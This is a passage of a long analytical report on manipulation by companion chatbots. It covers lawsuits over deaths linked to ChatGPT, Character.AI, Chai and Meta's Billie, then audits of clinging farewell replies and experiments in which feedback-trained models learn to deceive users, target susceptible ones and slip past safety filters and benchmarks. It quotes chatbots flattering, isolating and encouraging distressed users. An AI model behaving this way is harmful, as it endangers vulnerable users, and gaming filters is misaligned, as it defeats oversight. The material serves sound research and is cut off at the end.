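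Sydney had embarrassed Microsoft, but Billie's behaviour was within Meta's rules. Horwitz obtained an internal policy document of more than 200 pages that did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. It also allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, a provision Meta removed after Reuters asked about it. Meta confirmed the document was authentic but declined to comment on the death. Two people familiar with the discussions said Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Four months after Wongbandue died, Billie was still inviting a Reuters reporter on dates. Horwitz reported no lawsuit by the family, who said they wanted to warn the public.

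### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they describe how ChatGPT went from helping with his homework to being his closest confidant over a few months and thousands of chats.

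By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and being unable to feel anything. His parents say ChatGPT offered to explore these feelings with him and did not suggest professional help. When he said that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything and was still there. They also allege it gave him detailed information about suicide methods over several months. Near the end, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that somebody would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

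The quotations are probably accurate, since the family's lawyers took them from logs that OpenAI can check and would gain little by inventing them. But the lawyers chose which of the thousands of chats to quote, and words such as "suicide coach" are theirs. They concede that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, but call these perfunctory.

The claims about design are further from being proven. The Raines say OpenAI deliberately fostered dependency through human-like mannerisms, flattery, constant availability, a tendency to prolong conversations and a memory that stored intimate details. They also say the company could have blocked conversations about self-harm as it blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post that listed safeguards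 it hoped to improve and said its top priority was to make sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse".

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge decided on 30 January 2026 that 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', should proceed together. In July, lawyers for the families expected the number to reach 50 or more, and Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. Eight state attorneys general had filed their own suits against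 the company in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

### The cases beside Sydney

In the table, "none reported" means only that the published accounts contain no example. The entries for Setzer and Raine draw largely on what their parents allege.

| Chatbot | Declares love | Sets itself against partner or family | Claims to be a person | Discourages outside help | Agrees or opposes |
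|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Yes, to Roose | Yes, told Roose he did not love his wife | None reported, though it professed feelings | Yes, told a user that nobody would listen | Often opposes |
| Sarai (Replika, Chail) | Yes, and called its love real | None reported | No, called itself "a robot through and through" | None reported | Mostly agrees, but told him to live |
| Eliza (Chai, Belgian man) | Promised to stay forever | Yes, said he loved it more than his wife | None reported | Did not suggest help | Almost always agrees |
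| Character.AI (Setzer) | Yes, in role-play | Alleged effect: he withdrew from his family | Allegedly posed as a psychotherapist | Allegedly offered no help | Mostly agrees |
| Big sis Billie (Meta, Wongbandue) | Yes, unprompted | None reported | Yes, repeatedly | None reported | Agrees, and pushes further |
| ChatGPT (Raine) | No, called itself his friend | Yes, compared itself with his brother | None reported | Yes, urged him to hide his plans | Mostly agrees |

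Sydney's worst lines have counterparts in these cases. Eliza's remark about Claire is one. Billie also brought up love with a man who had not asked for it, and continued when he hesitated.

The last column shows the biggest difference. Sydney quarrelled with people, and most of them argued, laughed or took screenshots. The later chatbots mostly gave people what they seemed to want. The attempts to cut users off from others also differed. Sydney told the tester in India that nobody would believe her, which is so hostile that a reader would probably want to prove it wrong. ChatGPT's message about the brother is gentle, and flattering to a boy who felt unseen. It is closer to covert manipulation as Carroll and colleagues describe it, because a reader is less likely to notice its effect on his view of his family.

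The length of contact also matters. Roose spent one evening with Sydney, whereas Pierre talked to Eliza for six weeks and Raine talked to ChatGPT for about seven months, at any hour of the night. This difference shouldn't be given too much weight, though, because Wongbandue, who was confused, came to harm after a conversation of only a thousand words.

The companies also had different aims. Microsoft created Sydney's character by accident and tried to get rid of it. Replika sold companionship, and Character.AI sold characters to talk to. Meta had published its ambitions for digital friends, and Zuckerberg saw a large market in people who wanted more friends. When these companies' chatbots were affectionate, they were working roughly as designed. ChatGPT falls in between, and one question in the Raine case is how far OpenAI designed it to encourage attachment.

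### What the case reports can prove

A chat log is good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but it does not show whether the chatbot caused a death, because that depends on what would have happened without the chatbot.

People in distress look for someone to talk to, so heavy use of a chatbot can be a symptom of a crisis as well as a cause. Pierre was already withdrawing from his family when he found Eliza. With so many users, some deaths will follow conversations by chance. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. The attorneys general put the number of American Character.AI accounts at 21 million, and a random group of that many Americans would include nearly 3,000 suicides a year even if none of them had ever used a chatbot. The comparison is crude, because many accounts are dormant and young teenagers have a lower suicide rate. But it shows why a list of deaths cannot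 establish whether chatbots increase the number of suicides.

Families' interpretations deserve respect, but they have the same limits. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, is among those suing OpenAI. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had made Mathias believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. The count is evidence of what they discussed, but it doesn't establish how much of the belief came from ChatGPT rather than from Mathias himself.

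Some cases do contain evidence of influence. Wongbandue's is the clearest. He set out for an address that Billie had invented, to meet a woman who existed only in its messages. His fall was an accident, but without the invitation he would almost certainly not have been running for that train. Chail's case contains the next best evidence, and it is awkward for both sides. If his account is reliable enough to show that Sarai's remark about living made him stop, it is hard to dismiss the possibility that its earlier reassurance helped him to set out. The three people who died by suicide can no longer explain what the messages meant to them.

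One of Marcus's readers raised a harder objection. Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* allegedly set off a wave of suicides after 1774, and the reader asked what Eliza had done that Goethe had not. Marcus had already mentioned scale and the intimacy people develop with chatbots. Another difference is that a novel has the same ending for everyone, while a chatbot generates each reply from what the user has written. Chai could have decided in advance how Eliza should respond to a message about wanting to die, and it did so after Pierre's death. This is a reason to hold companies responsible for bad replies even when nobody can prove that a better one would have saved a life.

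Courts may not have to resolve the whole question either, because a product generally does not have to be the only cause of a death for its maker to be liable. But Character.AI and Google settled before anyone tested Garcia's evidence, and the OpenAI cases are still at an early stage, so there is no verdict yet on causation in any of the five.

### How much the critics of 2023 foresaw

Sydney's critics hardly predicted two of the cases. Chail's conversations with Sarai took place more than a year before Sydney became famous, and Pierre was probably talking to Eliza at about the time the first columns on Sydney appeared. The critics were describing something that had already begun, though most of them did not know it.

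The critics were right about who would get hurt. Margaret Mitchell had named children and unstable adults, and the five people were two teenagers, a lonely 19-year-old, a man in despair about the climate, and an old man with a damaged memory. L. M. Sacasas came closest to describing how it would happen, with a chatbot reinforcing a depressed person's darkest ideas. Carissa Véliz's objection to emojis, which seemed a little fussy in March 2023, seems more persuasive now because Billie's messages to Wongbandue all ended in hearts, according to his daughter.

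These cases also support the suspicion that labels would not be enough. Setzer and Chail both had reason to know they were talking to software. Sarai, Chail's chatbot, told him so, and he asked if its love had ever been real. Wongbandue had a label in front of him but may not have taken it in.

The critics' predictions about the companies were less accurate. Mieke De Ketelaere expected the trouble to come from obscure developers. Chai fits that description, but Meta and OpenAI are among the largest companies in the industry. Klein mainly feared that chatbots would persuade people on behalf of advertisers, but nobody in these five cases was being sold anything other than more conversation. Adi Robertson objected to a search engine with a personality, but few people in early 2023 seem to have imagined that a boy would start using a chatbot for geometry homework and later confide in it about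 suicide.

A rule against threats and insults would have changed almost nothing in these five conversations. Sydney probably made harm like this harder to imagine. People remembered it because it was rude and strange, and it led them to look for chatbots that threatened their users.

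## Audits and experiments on manipulation by companion chatbots

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues studied how companion chatbots respond when users say goodbye. A user who says goodbye has told the chatbot they want to leave, so any attempt to keep them is easy to spot. According to *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas had earlier found that companion chatbots made people feel less lonely, and he now wanted to study their downsides. His team collected replies systematically and measured how such replies affected people, neither of which anyone had done with Sydney.

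### What six apps replied to a goodbye

The team first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots instead of just closing the app. Nearly a quarter of users of three companion apps said goodbye, more often after long conversations.

The researchers audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. In each new conversation, they let the chatbot reply to four messages, then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now," picked at random from a prepared list. They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all. Two people independently sorted the replies into six tactics and agreed almost every time.

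| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
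| Restraint | Describes holding the user back | "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | None given | 3% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent, evidently because some replies used two tactics at once.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59 percent of its replies, Talkie in 57 percent, Replika in 31 percent, Character.AI in 26.5 percent and Chai in 13.5 percent. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellness, never did. The study's headline rate of 37 percent excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the rate to 31 percent.

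These replies came after only four exchanges, so they cannot be explained the way Microsoft explained Sydney's behavior, as the result of very long sessions. They seem to be part of how the apps normally talk. But the researchers wrote both the goodbyes and the small talk before them, so the audit gives a rate only for short conversations with new users and cannot show what an app sends to someone who has confided in it for six months.

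The rates also don't show which apps are most dangerous. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics, but it is the app on which the Belgian man talked to Eliza. Eliza's worst messages were replies to a man in despair, and an audit of goodbyes would have missed them.

A second audit, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), examined the features surrounding the conversation in five popular companion apps, of which only Replika was also in the Harvard study. One researcher followed a script through each app, from signing up to cancelling a paid subscription. The team then annotated the screen recordings for *dark patterns*, designs that, intentionally or not, steer users' choices to benefit the company at the users' expense. All five apps had many of them. Across the five, the team counted 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information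 alone. In Linky, unprompted messages arrived from strangers who might have been people or characters, and HiWaifu showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters whenever the user closed a chat.

Like the Harvard audit, this one documents what the products do but does not show that they left anyone worse off. Its definition of a dark pattern does avoid the argument about intent that made Sydney so hard to classify.

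### What the replies did to people

De Freitas and colleagues next ran three experiments with American adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot that the team had built on GPT-4 to sound like a companion app. Each person then chose one of three goodbye messages to send. Jessie gave one of six replies, assigned at random. Five used tactics from the audit (all except ignoring the goodbye), and the sixth wished the person a calm and peaceful day. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid for the extra time but did not say so beforehand.

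All five tactics kept people longer than the polite farewell did. Hinting at one more thing to say worked best. People who received that hint sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the polite farewell. This is the source of the "up to 14-fold" increase that Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) and others reported. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone replied to the polite farewell. In absolute terms, the best tactic gained three or four short messages and less than a minute and a half.

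The tactics that play on guilt or need drew fewer messages than the one that plays on curiosity. Jessie's plea that it existed solely for the user drew 0.93 messages on average, the lowest figure of the five, and the imaginary grab of the arm drew 1.59. These are still about four and seven times the figure for the polite farewell. But the famous 14-fold figure comes from the curiosity tactic, which differs from the appeals to guilt, love and fear that Sydney's critics had in mind. A friend who says "one more thing" at the door is not usually manipulating anyone, though the tactic is more dubious in a chatbot, which may have nothing to add and be promising something only to keep the user there.

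Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Those who felt more curious stayed longer after the hint. Those who felt angrier sent more messages but did not stay longer, probably because they wrote a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. This part of the analysis is weaker than the rest because the researchers assigned the replies at random but not the feelings.

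The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three quarters of them, people said again that they wanted to leave. One person wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol," but over 40 percent answered politely, and some reassured the chatbot as they left.

The researchers had told all the participants that they were talking to an AI. Karpas reports that most American state bills on chatbot safety rely on disclosure, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. The experiment suggests that such reminders would do little to prevent manipulation.

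The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral farewell after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hint worked equally well at both lengths. It also raised people's curiosity, from 52 to 68 points out of 100 in the longer conversations, while their enjoyment stayed the same.

The third experiment looked at the risks to the company. The researchers showed 1,137 people a goodbye and a reply from an invented app and asked what they would do. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the needy one and 74 after the grab of the arm. Both of those last two replies also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think that someone should sue the company. The hint had none of these effects, so a company that measured only engagement and complaints would have no reason to remove it.

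De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own data suggest something slightly different, since people rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply but did not hold it against the company.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the wording of a reply can keep people in a conversation. It is weaker evidence that apps keep people against their will, because the participants had not chosen to leave; the researchers had told them to say goodbye. Someone paid to chat may also ask about the "one more thing" just to be polite. The researchers did not follow up with participants, so the study can't show whether there was lasting harm.

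### A needy goodbye beside Sydney's replies to Roose

The Harvard Gazette took its title from a chatbot's reply that continues, "Please don't leave, I need you!" The coders classified the reply as emotional neglect. Sydney responded similarly when Roose asked it to change the subject. It proposed talking about love, and when he said he was happily married, it told him, "You're not in love, because you're not with me."

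In both cases the user tries to pull back, and the chatbot responds by expressing a need of its own instead of giving a reason to stay. Sydney repeatedly asked Roose whether he believed, trusted and liked it, which would fit the category of pressure to respond. When Roose asked to talk about films, Sydney suggested romantic ones, which looks like ignoring the goodbye, if asking to change the subject counts as a goodbye.

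But Roose had not said goodbye, so the audit would have had no reply to classify. None of its six tactics covers telling a man that his marriage is unhappy, which is what people remembered. Sydney also said this after a long conversation in which Roose had encouraged intimacy, while the apps used their tactics after only four exchanges. Microsoft, unlike the companies behind the companion apps, had nothing to gain from the behavior.

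Sydney used something like the most effective tactic earlier in the evening, when it offered to tell Roose a secret. The needy replies that followed did not win him over, which is roughly what one would expect from the experiments.

Users who have had relationships with chatbots report behavior closer to Sydney's. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 also shared extracts from their chats. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him and responded with disbelief when she swore that she did. Another woman's Character.AI companion asked about her human boyfriend, "Oh, why do you have another man?" and told her that it could be better. She began calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" when she talked to it. A third said her companion threatened to kill itself when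 she wanted to break up, which frightened her although she knew it was not a real person.

Another user had based that last chatbot on a book character with a mental illness, so its threat may have been role-play of the kind McGregor saw in Sydney, though it was no less frightening to read. The study cannot show how common these experiences are, because the researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached people who had posted publicly about their relationships, and people with dramatic stories are more likely to post. But it does show users changing their behaviour to suit a jealous chatbot, which a ten-minute experiment could hardly capture.

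### Loneliness, attachment and wellbeing

Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on media, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 about AI companions in 2025. Rauh and colleagues report that 72 percent had used one at least once and 52 percent used one regularly. A third used them socially, such as for friendship, emotional support, role-play or romance, and as many as a third had chosen to discuss something serious with one instead of with a person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, adds that 12 percent had used them for emotional or mental health support. The survey shows how many young people could be affected, but not whether they are better or worse off. For example, a teenager who tells a chatbot something serious might otherwise have told nobody.

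The best evidence in favour of companions concerns loneliness. In experiments that the review describes, talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, both right after a conversation and over a week, apparently because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an ordinary assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant, but the comparison was not quite fair because the human pairs had briefly met in person first. The review also mentions a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved students' wellbeing.

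Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week study of ChatGPT use in 2025. People who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways, according to a summary in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025). Although the study was an experiment, this finding is a correlation. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonelier people may have chosen to use it more.

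Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, got around this problem by controlling how the chatbot behaved. They made the model warmer or colder by a chosen amount using a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern added to or subtracted from its internal numbers. Unlike a written instruction, this is hard for a user to override. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in getting closer to the user. The coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had only one conversation.

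The warmer versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but the difference had shrunk to 4 by the twentieth session. Attachment, however, increased. People who talked to the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. They also felt less and less understood by it. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction, though their participants were nowhere near addicted. After four weeks, the conversations had not discernibly improved people's psychological or social health.

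This result is the strongest evidence that a chatbot's style can create attachment. It doesn't show that the attachment did any damage, because finding no benefit is different from finding harm. Participants also used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day, and some spent that time debating British policy, which is very different from what people do on Replika. The result doesn't contradict the studies of loneliness, because a conversation can make someone feel better for an evening without leaving them better off a month later.

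Only surveys cover longer periods. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so, and had come to use it more for companionship and confide in it more. This continued use was associated with lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person mainly accounted for the association.

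The effects were small, however, and the design cannot show whether the chatbot use came first. People's use of the chatbot at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. Wellbeing was linked to their use at the time of the second survey, when the researchers also asked about time spent with other people. The figures would look the same if people whose friends had moved away that year had become unhappier and turned to Character.AI as a result. Nearly two thirds of the original group had also dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment site, though the researchers tried to correct for this.

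Other recent work suggests that average effects hide differences between users. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research in which people with fewer offline friends were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company, and such use was associated with lower wellbeing. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports from earlier studies that companions can temporarily relieve an isolated person's loneliness, but that heavy, dependent use can replace human contact and make loneliness worse, particularly for people who had little support to begin with. Occasional conversations may therefore help isolated people most, though these people may also be the most vulnerable to harm from habitual use.

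### From design to harm

Knox and colleagues describe how a companion chatbot's design might lead to harm. Possible causes include commercial incentives, training a system to maximise engagement, rushed product development and training text in which lovers are often jealous. In their account, these produce traits in the chatbot that lead to harms such as loss of autonomy, worse relationships with other people or, at the extreme, death. They analyse four traits in detail and discuss fourteen more briefly. They count a companion as harmful if people would have been better off without it, or with a more responsibly designed one.

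Under the second comparison, a chatbot that relieves some loneliness could still be harmful if a version without the guilt trips would have relieved it just as well. Flourish suggests that such versions are possible, at least for goodbyes.

Knox and colleagues use Sydney's conversation with Roose to illustrate *high attachment anxiety*, by which they mean neediness, jealousy and hostility when the user turns to anyone else. They expect users of such a chatbot to see less of other people to avoid upsetting it. They acknowledge that most of the links they propose are hypotheses they did not test. Other researchers have tested some of these links, either before or since.

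| Proposed link | Evidence | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| The pursuit of engagement makes companions needy | Five apps used the farewell tactics and a wellness app did not | No, because the apps differ in many other ways |
| Manipulative replies keep people talking after they say goodbye | De Freitas and colleagues' experiments | Yes, over minutes |
| A warm, personal style creates attachment | Kirk and colleagues' trial | Yes, over four weeks |
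| Jealous companions make people withdraw from others | Interviews by Chen and Hiniker | No, only individual accounts |
| Heavy use replaces human contact and lowers wellbeing | Zhang and colleagues' surveys | Only as a correlation |
| A companion that never ends the relationship leaves users feeling guilty | Posts by Replika users | No |
| Withdrawing a companion causes grief | Users' reactions to changes in Replika and ChatGPT | No, though the reports are numerous |
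| Pleas for protection make people reluctant to switch a machine off | A 2018 experiment with a small robot that objected | Yes, for a robot |

Researchers have mostly tested short-term effects, such as how a reply changes what someone does in the next few minutes or how a chatbot's style changes how attached they feel within a month. No experiment has traced the whole path from a chatbot's design to lasting injury in a user. De Freitas and colleagues also do not know whether the farewell tactics came from developers' instructions, from training on users' reactions or from something else.

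The evidence is thinnest for the people the critics of 2023 worried about most. Participants in the Harvard experiments were in their forties on average. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants throughout to protect them, and Zhang and colleagues surveyed only adults. Teenagers appear in the survey of use but in none of these three studies, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment that assigned a suicidal 14-year-old to a possessive chatbot.

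Even a large trial could easily miss a rare but serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial with 2,000 people would include about two such cases, too few to distinguish from chance. At the same rate, a product with tens of millions of users would seriously harm tens of thousands of them.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses real conversations with Character.AI, Replika and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to find out how the main platforms respond to users in distress, which was previously unknown. Character.AI had no dominant way of responding, probably because its users create the characters, so the reply a distressed teenager gets there may depend on which character they chose.

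## Experiments on how models come to manipulate users

The Harvard audit did not determine what caused the apps' clinging farewells. Experiments on models have found at least two ways they can come to manipulate people. Training can reward a model for influencing the people who judge it, or a conversation can pull a model out of the character its makers gave it. Whether manipulating users and escaping human control are the same technical problem depends a good deal on which of these caused a chatbot's behavior.

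### Training a model on users' approval

Companies usually pay people to rate a chatbot's answers during training, but reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up, are free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from these reactions.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users. One wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and another rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. This rating was the reward. After each round, the researchers treated the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs down. They adjusted the model to make replies like those in the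 top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely, then ran new conversations with the adjusted model.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling again | Encourage the user |
| Bookings | News that the booking had worked, though the booking tool always failed | Claim success, or put the user off booking |
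| Advice on a risky step | The user taking the step, which the simulation made enjoyable | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of stealing medicine from her workplace to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. She wanted permission, and the researchers had rewarded the model for pleasing her, though they had not instructed it to encourage theft or help conceal it.

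### Two susceptible users in a hundred

Many people who ask for help with an addiction would give a low rating to a chatbot that encouraged it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only some users, the susceptible ones, who would reward harmful encouragement. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep. The notes on susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes on the others described independent people. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to give everyone else sensible advice.

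A hypothetical example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose sensible advice earns a rating of 7 from most users but 5 from a susceptible one, while harmful encouragement earns 2 from most users and 9 from a susceptible one. With 100 users, 2 of them susceptible, a model that gives everyone sensible advice averages 6.96. A model that encourages everyone averages 2.14, so training would quickly eliminate that behaviour. But a model that encourages only the two susceptible users averages 7.04. Training still favours this small gain, and a company watching the average would see satisfaction rise by about 1 percent.

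Encouragement can raise the model's average rating even if the model recognizes these users imperfectly. With the same ratings, encouragement gains 4 points when the user is susceptible and loses 5 when they are not, so it raises the average whenever the chance that the user is susceptible is above about 56 percent. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are susceptible, and 180 of those 200 use a certain phrase. If 1 percent of the others, or 98 people, also use it, someone who uses the phrase has a 65 percent chance of being susceptible. Encouraging everyone who uses it then raises the average rating, although those 98 people also get the harmful advice. If 5 percent of the others use it, the chance falls to 27 percent and encouragement lowers the average rating.

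This arithmetic matters because the notes in the experiment were a strong clue to which users were susceptible. When the researchers replaced the notes with an arbitrary clue, so that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the red group even faster. When both kinds of user began with identical messages and differed only later in the conversation, the model made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with the others. But these follow-up tests used equal numbers of each kind of user, so they do not show that a faint clue would be enough for the model to learn to target susceptible users when they are only 2 in 100, and the calculation suggests that it might not be.

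### Which safeguards failed

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful replies. They did improve the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, which made it look safer than it was. The model trained with users of whom 2 percent were susceptible scored about the same as the original on these tests, probably because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered its bad behaviour.

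Next, the researchers had another model read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. The filter missed this, and a user would find it much harder to notice than a missing ticket.

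Williams and colleagues also let the trained model reason privately before replying. In that reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive them. This looks like intent, the feature of manipulation that nobody could establish for Sydney. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

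The biggest weakness is that no real people took part. A language model told to play a gullible gambler may reward flattery more reliably than a real gullible gambler would. The effect also appeared in another family of models, Google's Gemma 2, so it is not specific to Llama. The researchers cite a separate study with human evaluators, led by Jiaxin Wen, in which training on ratings made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. That study supports the general mechanism but provides little evidence about people in distress.

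### Tuning for engagement at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's account of training on real users to improve the models behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement, both how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did. Of the eight models released after the public launch in July 2024, seven improved on the model before them. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much they used them.

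Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta also built models to predict how users would react, including whether they would write again within ten minutes. By that standard, the farewell tactics in the Harvard experiments would probably count as improvements.

Nie and colleagues decided not to reward the chatbot directly for such reactions. They had noticed that people often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so a model could learn to flatter instead of improving its answers. They still used predictions of two reactions, a thumbs up and a further message, to help choose which replies went into the training data. Meta's engineers had evidently run into a mild form of the problem that Williams and colleagues simulated, and had partly avoided it.

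Their account also shows that a company is likely to catch a fault that lowers engagement. The twelfth version scored unusually well with the model that predicted annotators' preferences, but users engaged with it slightly less deeply than before. The team concluded that they had pushed the training too far and set a limit for later versions, and engagement recovered. The same check would not have caught a version that raised engagement by making lonely people more dependent. Meta screened messages for safety, but the main quality measures the team lists cover matters such as emojis, needless refusals and a preachy tone, not dependence or users' wellbeing.

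Thongbue Wongbandue exchanged messages with Big sis Billie on Messenger during this period, though the team does not say whether Meta's own personas ran on these models. Other companies also train on users' reactions; Williams and colleagues cite an interview with Replika's chief executive and a March 2023 paper from Chai. Such training is therefore a reasonable explanation for manipulation by companion apps, though nobody outside the companies has traced a particular message to it.

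### How a conversation changes the persona

The second route requires no reward for manipulation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines how firmly a model stays in the helpful character that its training gives it. The study used three openly available models because its method requires access to a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. An earlier technique, persona vectors, had found patterns in these numbers for single traits such as sycophancy. Lu and colleagues extended it to whole characters.

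The researchers told each model to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each character. They averaged the model's activations over the answers that were in character to get a point for each one. They found the point for the ordinary assistant in the same way and drew a line to it from the average of all the others. A reply's position along this line, the *Assistant Axis*, measures how much the model is behaving like the ordinary assistant. Consultants and reviewers were close to the assistant, and ghosts and bards were far from it. When the researchers pushed the models' activations away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to claim a human name and past. When pushed harder, some began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

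The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to fifteen turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like talks and in discussions of what AI is. How close a reply was to that persona depended mostly on the user's latest message. Emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own nature pulled it away, while practical requests and technical questions kept it close or brought it back.

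Two of the conversations involved distressed users. In one, a user who was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience decided never to speak to other people again. The model, Qwen 3 32B, wrote "I will be with you forever" and missed a possible reference to suicide. In the other, a user who had grown attached to Llama 3.3 70B wrote about leaving the world behind. The model approved, saying they would escape "the pain, the suffering, and the heartache of the real world", a reply uncomfortably close to what Eliza wrote to the Belgian man.

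The correction, called *activation capping*, moves a reply's position back up to a floor whenever it falls below it. The floor is set roughly where ordinary assistant replies lie. On prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent. It did not make the models worse at mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions or a test of emotional intelligence. For distressed users, Lu and colleagues only replayed individual conversations. With capping, both models gently suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. The researchers do not claim that these replies were the best possible.

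How far a model drifts from the assistant persona doesn't by itself determine how harmful its answers are. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives many more harmful answers. The models tested were smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with human users, but nobody appears to have done so.

### Which mechanism fits Sydney

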